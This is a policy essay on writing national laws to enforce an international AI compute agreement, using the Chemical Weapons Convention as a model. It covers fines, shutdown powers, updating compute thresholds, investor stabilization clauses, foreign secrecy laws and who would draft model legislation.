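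ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets out grounds for a fine that resemble the offences in a chemical weapons law. They include ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer and failing to give the Commission access to a model. Negligence is enough for a fine, whereas the American civil fines require a willful violation. But Article 101 applies only to companies that provide general-purpose models, so a host state could not use it against an operator or a reseller.

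Turnover is a poor basis for fining some AI developers. A new company could rent all of Tenant A's capacity, at about $1.2 billion a year, before it had sold anything. Its maximum fine under the EU formula would be €15 million, slightly more than 1 per cent of its annual rent. A host state could also allow fines based on the amount of computing involved. Inspectors found that Tenant A could not account for about 25.8 million chip-hours, which cost it roughly $52 million at $2 an hour. A fine of up to twice that cost would grow with the size of the violation and would not depend on the company's reported turnover.

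The table assumes that Tenant A's group has a turnover of $20 billion and that the company withholds its logs for 30 days.

| Basis of the fine | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| American daily fine | 30 × $48,119 | $1.4 million |
| Daily fine equal to the rent | 30 × $3.36 million | $101 million |
| Twice the cost of the unexplained computing | 2 × 25.8 million × $2 | $103 million |
| 3 per cent of turnover | 0.03 × $20 billion | $600 million |

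A daily fine suits an ongoing refusal, because the company can end the fine by complying. A training run that is already over can't be stopped, so a single fine based on turnover or computing works better there. The law could allow both for a company that trained a model secretly and then refused to hand over the logs.

Even the largest of these fines might not deter a determined company. Suppose Tenant A expected a hidden training run to earn it $1 billion and thought it had an even chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $2 billion for the company to expect a loss, which is more than three times the maximum under the EU formula. The kit also makes a chemical weapon forfeit to the state. An AI law could likewise order a company to delete a model trained in a prohibited run and forbid anyone to offer it to users. Tenant A may already have copied the model abroad, so the order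 would need to bind companies in the other member states too.

The fine would also be hard to collect from a tenant with no assets in the country. The host state could require a deposit or bank guarantee before a foreign tenant takes any capacity. Thirty days' rent, about $101 million here, would cover the daily fine in the table. The American rule on deductions would also help if the state owed the company a tax refund or a subsidy.

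### Licenses, electricity and chips

Other sanctions may worry a company more than a fine. Under the kit, licensing regulations must provide for suspending and revoking licenses. If a government suspects that a building is a chemical weapons factory, it must seize the building and, where necessary, suspend all work there except safety and security. If the suspicion proves correct, the factory must close and the state must have it destroyed or converted.

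The same two steps would work for a data center. The authority could suspend a tenant's registration as soon as it had reasonable grounds, and a judge would review the order within days. It could revoke the registration only after a full hearing. The sanction should apply to the tenant's registration rather than the operator's license, unless the operator took part in the violation. Limiting the sanction in this way would keep it from affecting Tenant B, as the separate power controls would.

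Cutting the electricity is the fastest way to stop prohibited computing. The order should cover all sources of power, since the site may have its own generators, but cooling, fire protection, security and the inspectors' cameras need to stay on. Data in the chips' working memory would be lost when the power went off, so the operator should first save whatever it can for the inspectors. For smaller breaches, the authority could refuse a new or larger grid connection until the company files its declarations. This would penalize an expanding company heavily without interrupting service to its existing customers.

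A ban on importing accelerators works slowly, because the 100,000 chips already on the site would keep running. It would do little to stop a training run that ends in three weeks. It is a more serious threat to an operator that needs new chips to stay competitive. One host state's ban would matter far more if the other members also refused to supply the operator.

### Would a small state punish a large investor?

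A host state may have all these powers and never use them. The accelerators at the invented site would cost about $3.1 billion, which could make the site the largest foreign investment in a small country. A minister who fined the tenant might lose the next data center to a neighboring country, and the tenant's home government might retaliate. Investment contracts could also limit the sanctions the minister can impose.

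The CWC's record gives some support to this objection. Member states did not penalize the governments that missed the 2005 deadline, and none has ever requested a challenge inspection. If governments are this reluctant to confront each other, they may do little about a host state that is lenient with its investors.

However, the investor's threat to leave is weaker once the site exists, because the building, cooling equipment and grid connection cannot move, and moving 100,000 accelerators would take time and require notice to the authority. The threat is strongest before construction, when a government is competing for the project. States should therefore agree on minimum penalties in the treaty, so that a company could not escape them by choosing another member. It could still choose a country outside the agreement, unless the members refused to export accelerators there.

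The members could also discourage leniency by agreeing to stop supplying chips to any host state that repeatedly failed to enforce its law. A minister would then have to weigh one investor's displeasure against the loss of the whole industry. This would work only if the large chip-producing countries were willing to cut off supply, including when the investor was one of their own companies.

Enforcement also depends on who makes the decision. A daily fine can start automatically when a deadline passes, and the authority can draw it from the tenant's deposit. The minister then doesn't have to decide to punish anyone, and could stop the fine only by intervening publicly. Larger fines and shutdown orders still require a judgment, but an independent regulator or a court could make it with less concern than a minister about losing the next investment. A small state would probably still hesitate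 to close a $3 billion site. It could more easily collect a fine from money the tenant had already deposited, and the tenant's home state could impose the heavier penalties if its law covered its companies' conduct abroad.

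## Keeping an AI law current and getting it adopted

Every fine and warrant in an AI law would depend on the thresholds for who has to report, and those thresholds would soon go out of date. The CWC's members faced a similar problem when they added to their list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. Five years after the change took effect, fewer than half of the members had confirmed that it applied in their national law.

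### The 2020 change to the chemical list

In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, to poison the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The attack broke the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. But the convention's Schedule 1 did not list Novichoks, so a state that made some to test protective equipment did not have to declare them.

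On 27 November 2019, the Conference adopted two proposals, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia. Together they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. Chemistry World's *Chemical weapons watchdog to add Novichok agents to list* reported that these were the first chemicals added to the treaty's list.

No state had to ratify the change, because Article XV of the treaty has a simplified procedure for changing its technical annexes. The new list took effect for every member on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the Director-General notified them. Governments also had the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), dated 14 January, almost five months before the list took effect.

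The OPCW gives the position in July 2025:

| Region | Parties | Laws covering all initial measures | New list in law, or no change needed | In progress | No action or no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 25 | 13 | 1 | 38 |
| Asia | 56 | 38 | 19 | 5 | 32 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 23 | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 18 | 17 | 0 | 16 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 26 | 21 | 2 | 6 |
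| Total | 193 | 130 | 82 | 12 | 99 |

The 99 include the 27 states with no law on record, which had nothing to amend. The other 72 have at least a partial law, and some may have updated it without telling the OPCW or may not need to update it. Still, having a complete law does not ensure that it stays current. Every Eastern European party has one, but only about half had confirmed that the new list applied.

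### Four ways to refer to a list

After the 2019 decisions, the Secretariat looked at how national laws refer to the treaty's list of chemicals and found at least four methods. Some states copy the list into the implementing law, and others into regulations or administrative directives. Some include the chemicals in a national control list, often alongside other goods with both civilian and military uses, and others refer directly to the treaty's annex.

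A direct reference is the only method that can update the law automatically, and only if it covers later amendments. A reference to the annex "as adopted in 1993" is as fixed as a copy. The 2010 kit's definition of the convention, described earlier, avoids this. With the other methods, someone has to change the national text, and how long that takes depends largely on who has to do it.

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the list in its regulations, so it could add the chemicals without a vote in Congress. The Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations* (2021) contains the rule, which took effect on 7 January 2021, seven months late. It was late even though the bureau had asked companies in August 2019, before the Conference voted, whether the listing would harm their business. None replied, and the bureau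 estimated that very few American commercial plants, if any, made the chemicals.

New Zealand's act reproduces the whole treaty in a schedule, which the government can amend without passing another act. A government with this power may still be slow to use it. New Zealand's government amended the schedule through the *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act Schedule Amendment Order 2022*, on legislation.govt.nz, which took effect on 15 December 2022.

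Canada had copied the list into its act, so parliament had to amend the act to update the list. *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2024) deletes the copy and defines the convention "as amended from time to time". It became law on 20 June 2024, at the third attempt. According to the Parliament of Canada, the foreign minister introduced the first bill on 10 March 2020, before the new list took effect. That bill lapsed when the session ended in August. The Senate passed a second bill in December 2020, but it did not become law. A third followed in June 2022.

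Hardly anyone seems to have objected to the bill's content. openparliament.ca's *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* records the December 2023 debate, in which Rob Oliphant, speaking for the government, noted that the Senate had passed the bill without objection. He complained that the opposition had twice blocked debate in the House of Commons. He also said that the treaty prevailed over the outdated copy in the act, so the new chemicals had needed government authorization in Canada since June 2020. A company that read only the act, however, would have found the outdated list.

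| Country | Where the list was | Who changed it | Delay after 7 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Regulations | A government agency | 7 months |
| New Zealand | Schedule to the act | The government, by order | 30 months |
| Canada | Schedule to the act | Parliament | 48 months |

Three countries are too few to prove that one method is faster, and the OPCW does not say how many of the 82 states used each method. But even an uncontroversial two-clause bill can take more than four years, as one did in Canada.

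### Updating an AI threshold

These delays did little harm, because so few companies make the chemicals. They would matter more for AI. Suppose better training methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. After a delay of *t* years, a company could train the same model with

1 ÷ 2ᵗ of the original computation

Over a delay as long as the American one, the compute needed to train a given model would fall to two-thirds of its original level. It would fall to less than a fifth over New Zealand's delay and to a sixteenth over Canada's. The earlier example required developers to give individual notice of training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and a monthly total for smaller ones. After four years, a model that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 6 × 10²², so its developer would report it only as part of the monthly total.

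A threshold can also become too strict and flood the authority with notices, so the law needs a quick way to raise or lower it.

The simplest way to keep the law current is to refer to the threshold in the agreement "as amended from time to time", as Canada now does for chemicals. One objection is that foreign governments could then change the country's law, including its criminal law, without a vote in its parliament. In NRDC v. EPA, a 2006 case about the ozone-depleting pesticide methyl bromide, a US federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol as binding domestic law, partly because doing so would raise doubts about handing lawmaking power to an international body. Another objection is that citizens may not know the rule has changed, particularly if the only official text is in a foreign language.

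The alternative is to let a minister change the figure by regulation. British critics call a provision that lets a minister rewrite an act of parliament a Henry VIII clause. Section 36 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* lets a minister change the act only to give effect to an amendment of the treaty. An order that changes only the list of chemicals stands unless either house of parliament votes to annul it, while any other order needs the approval of both houses.

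Some constitutions restrict this method more tightly when the penalty is prison. In 2016, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a criminal provision in a law on beef labels. The provision punished breaches of European rules but let a ministry specify which breaches were crimes. The court held that parliament had to decide that itself.

The EU's AI Act already uses the second method. It lets the European Commission change the computing threshold for models with systemic risk, for example if algorithms or hardware become more efficient. The European Parliament or the Council of the EU can object to a change. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

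A host state could combine the two methods. Its parliament would set a wide range for each threshold, say 10²¹ to 10²⁷ FLOP for reports on training runs. If the agreement's threshold changed within that range, the new figure would apply automatically on the date it took effect internationally, and the authority would have to publish it in the official gazette. Companies would have to report under the new figure from that date, but nobody could be imprisoned for ignoring it until 30 days after publication. A figure outside the range would need a vote in parliament. This should answer much of the objection to automatic reference, since elected legislators would have approved the limits, but a drafter would still have to check the arrangement against the constitution.

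The law also needs a rule for training already in progress when the threshold changes. If the threshold fell from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP while Tenant A was halfway through a run whose size was between the two, it would be too late for the tenant to give notice before starting. The law could instead give the tenant 14 days to report the run.

Any list leaves something out, however often governments update it. In August 2020, two months after the new Schedule 1 took effect, an attacker poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that the treaty's general ban covered but, according to Oliphant, the new list did not. An AI law should similarly let the authority require a report on a training run below the threshold if it has grounds to think the resulting model would be as capable as those the agreement controls.

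### Promises that the law will not change

A host state may have agreed to a stabilization clause, which protects an investor's project from the effects of new laws. Some clauses exempt the project from later laws, while others apply those laws but require the state to compensate the investor for the cost. Mining companies often ask for these clauses because they spend a great deal before earning anything and cannot move the mine afterwards. An investor in a large data center could make the same argument.

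A dispute over the Cerro Verde copper mine in Peru shows how such a clause works. In 1998 Peru agreed to keep the mine's tax and administrative rules stable for 15 years. Peru introduced a mining royalty in 2004, and its tax authority later charged the royalty on ore processed at a new plant, arguing that the agreement covered only the project described in 1998. Freeport-McMoRan, the American company that controls the mine, took Peru to arbitration in 2020. The tribunal rejected the company's claims in 2024, but by then the royalty dispute had lasted well over a decade.

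The same question could arise if the owner of the 100 MW site added another hall. Suppose the owner's contract with the state promised compensation for any cost of a later law, and inspectors took Tenant A's accelerators out of service for two days. At the rent assumed earlier, that would cost $6.7 million, and the owner might try to recover its share from the state. The contract would not excuse the state from its duties under the AI agreement, so the state would have to admit the inspectors and might also have to compensate the owner.

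New contracts can avoid this if their stabilization clauses exclude laws that carry out the AI agreement, including later changes to it. The implementing law should forbid officials to sign a clause without that exclusion. Existing contracts are harder to fix, because a statute that overrode them could itself give the investor a claim. The state could instead ask the investor for a waiver. In 2003, after criticism from human rights groups, the consortium behind the Baku–Tbilisi–Ceyhan oil pipeline promised not to use its contracts to claim compensation for certain human rights, health, safety and environmental laws. An investor that wanted more land, a bigger grid connection or a new tax concession would have a reason to sign a similar commitment.

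Even without a contract, a foreign investor may have rights under an investment treaty between its home country and the host state. These treaties typically require compensation for expropriation and "fair and equitable" treatment, and investors can usually take the state to arbitration without going through its courts. The tobacco company Philip Morris used such a treaty to challenge Uruguay's rules on cigarette packets. In 2016 the tribunal dismissed the claim and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs. It found that Uruguay had made no specific promise to leave its rules unchanged, and gave weight to the international tobacco convention, which Uruguay had joined.

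That ruling is encouraging for a state that regulates data centers under an AI agreement, although other tribunals do not have to follow it. The state's position would be weaker if it had promised a particular investor never to inspect the site, or if it enforced the law only against foreign companies. The AI agreement could also specify that the measures it requires do not breach investment treaties between its members, but an investor from a non-member country could still bring a claim.

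### Foreign laws that forbid disclosure

A company that rents computing capacity abroad may face penalties at home for giving inspectors information that the host state's law requires. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese developer that rented capacity abroad but kept its logs in China might need permission before giving them to the host state.

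American export controls, by contrast, apply to technology wherever it is. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it, even if no document leaves the room. Letting inspectors read documents only on the premises would protect the tenant's secrets but might still require a US license.

European data protection law is more accommodating to international agreements. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign authority's order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. An AI agreement could provide that basis if it covered such orders and the EU or the member state concerned had joined it.

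Each member would therefore have to issue a general license or approval in its own law for disclosures to the inspectorate, so that a company did not have to apply for one during a five-day notice period. The promise suggested earlier, not to block these disclosures, would not be enough. This duty matters even for members with no large data centers, because their companies may be tenants in data centers elsewhere.

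The host state's law must also deal with a tenant that refuses to comply because of foreign law. The tenant would argue that the threat of prosecution at home is a "reasonable excuse" of the kind the British act accepts. An AI law could accept this excuse only if the tenant had promptly applied to its home country for permission and had told the authority about the restriction when it registered. A tenant from a country that refused permission should not be able to rent capacity above the threshold. Otherwise, companies with something to hide would have a reason to incorporate in countries with strict secrecy laws.

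### What to enact first

Many parliaments would postpone a single bill with all these rules because it would be long. The CWC's division into initial and additional measures suggests a way to split it, but some states may then pass the bans and leave out the rest. By July 2025, 153 states had told the OPCW that their laws fully prohibited chemical weapons and 150 that they fully punished violations, but only 118 reported full powers of access for inspectors. Many of the others may have no plants to inspect, but the numbers fit the earlier point that bans pass more easily than duties on business.

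An AI agreement should include a few inspection powers among its initial measures. Otherwise, a country that had declared no large data center could not let inspectors look for a secret one.

| | Every party, before joining | Hosts of large sites, before the first one opens |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | A National Authority with power to issue regulations | Trained escorts and a judge available at short notice |
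| Reports | Operators above the threshold identify themselves; importers report accelerators | Registers of accelerators, tenants' forecasts, notices of training runs |
| Inspections | Access for challenge inspections anywhere in the country | Routine inspections, monitoring devices, copies of logs kept on site |
| Penalties | Punishment for prohibited training, including by the state's companies abroad, and for obstruction or leaks | Deposits, fines linked to computing, separate power controls for each tenant |
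| Other laws | Automatic updating; approval for the state's companies to disclose information to the inspectorate | Limits on stabilization clauses; waivers of immunity |

The second group cannot wait until someone proposes a data center. A company can build a large one in a year or two, and Chile's experience suggests that the law and its regulations could take longer. An investor also has the most leverage at the proposal stage.

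It would be better to pass both groups in one act and let the additional rules take effect automatically when an operator applies for a building permit or grid connection above the threshold. A country without large sites when it voted would have no operators to oppose the additional rules. However, legislators would have to approve a long chapter that might never apply, which could delay the essential initial measures. If the full bill stalled, the government could pass those measures alone and forbid large sites until parliament had adopted the rest. The ban would take one clause and would give companies that wanted to build a reason to press for the remaining rules.

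### Who would help with the drafting

Several international bodies offered governments help with AI policy in 2025 and 2026. Dozens of countries have used a readiness assessment from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, which reviews a country's laws and institutions against the agency's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. The assessment can show, for example, that a country has no data protection law, but it covers ethical policy, not treaty verification.

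The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, has a framework convention on AI that opened for signature in September 2024. The convention requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities, or companies acting for them, use AI. Each party must have its own oversight mechanism, as the convention does not create an international inspectorate. It does not cover national defense.

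In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. The panel assesses evidence without prescribing policy, the dialogue is a forum for discussion, and neither drafts laws.

None of these bodies appears to offer sample clauses for admitting international inspectors to a data center, which is unsurprising because no agreement yet requires it. The first host states would have little to copy, so someone would have to write an AI counterpart to the 2010 kit.

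The inspectorate's staff would know the agreement best. They would see every country's drafts and could warn one government about a mistake another had made. But they would be helping to draft their own powers, and might ask for more access than the agreement gives them. Later they would have to judge whether laws they had helped to write were adequate. The inspectorate might not exist until the agreement took effect, but states would need their laws before then. The CWC had a preparatory commission from 1993 to 1997, and a similar body for AI could publish model texts while governments were still ratifying.

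A non-governmental organization such as VERTIC could start earlier, since it has no inspection powers to expand. It has compared the laws of many countries, and its experience with warrants, confidentiality and penalties would transfer fairly well to data centers, but it would need technical advisers on chips and training runs. Its independence would depend on its donors, and a government would have reason to be wary of a drafting service paid for by AI companies or run by campaigners for a particular limit on AI.

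A donor state can offer money and, as in the OPCW's mentoring program, officials who have carried out a similar law. But the states with the most AI expertise are often home to the largest tenants. An American or Chinese official who helped a small host state write its inspection law would be deciding how closely that state could examine American or Chinese companies, and perhaps their rivals, so even honest advice would look suspect.

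The inspectorate, or its preparatory commission, should therefore write the model text and check the finished laws. An independent organization should adapt the text to each country, and donor states should pay into a common fund instead of choosing whom to help. Neighboring countries could share some of the work. So could countries with a common language and similar legal codes, because they can reuse much of one another's drafting, which matters when few lawyers know the subject. During the year to July 2025, the OPCW signed a cooperation agreement with the Community of Portuguese-Speaking Countries that includes work on chemical weapons laws.

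The OPCW's current work on chemical security is one model for collecting that knowledge. Between 2022 and 2024 it held regional workshops on national rules. It then brought together experts from every regional group to turn the findings into a compendium of best practices, which it expected to publish by 2026. AI officials could begin the same way, even before agreeing on a treaty, by comparing how their countries already inspect telecommunications networks, power stations and data centers for other purposes.
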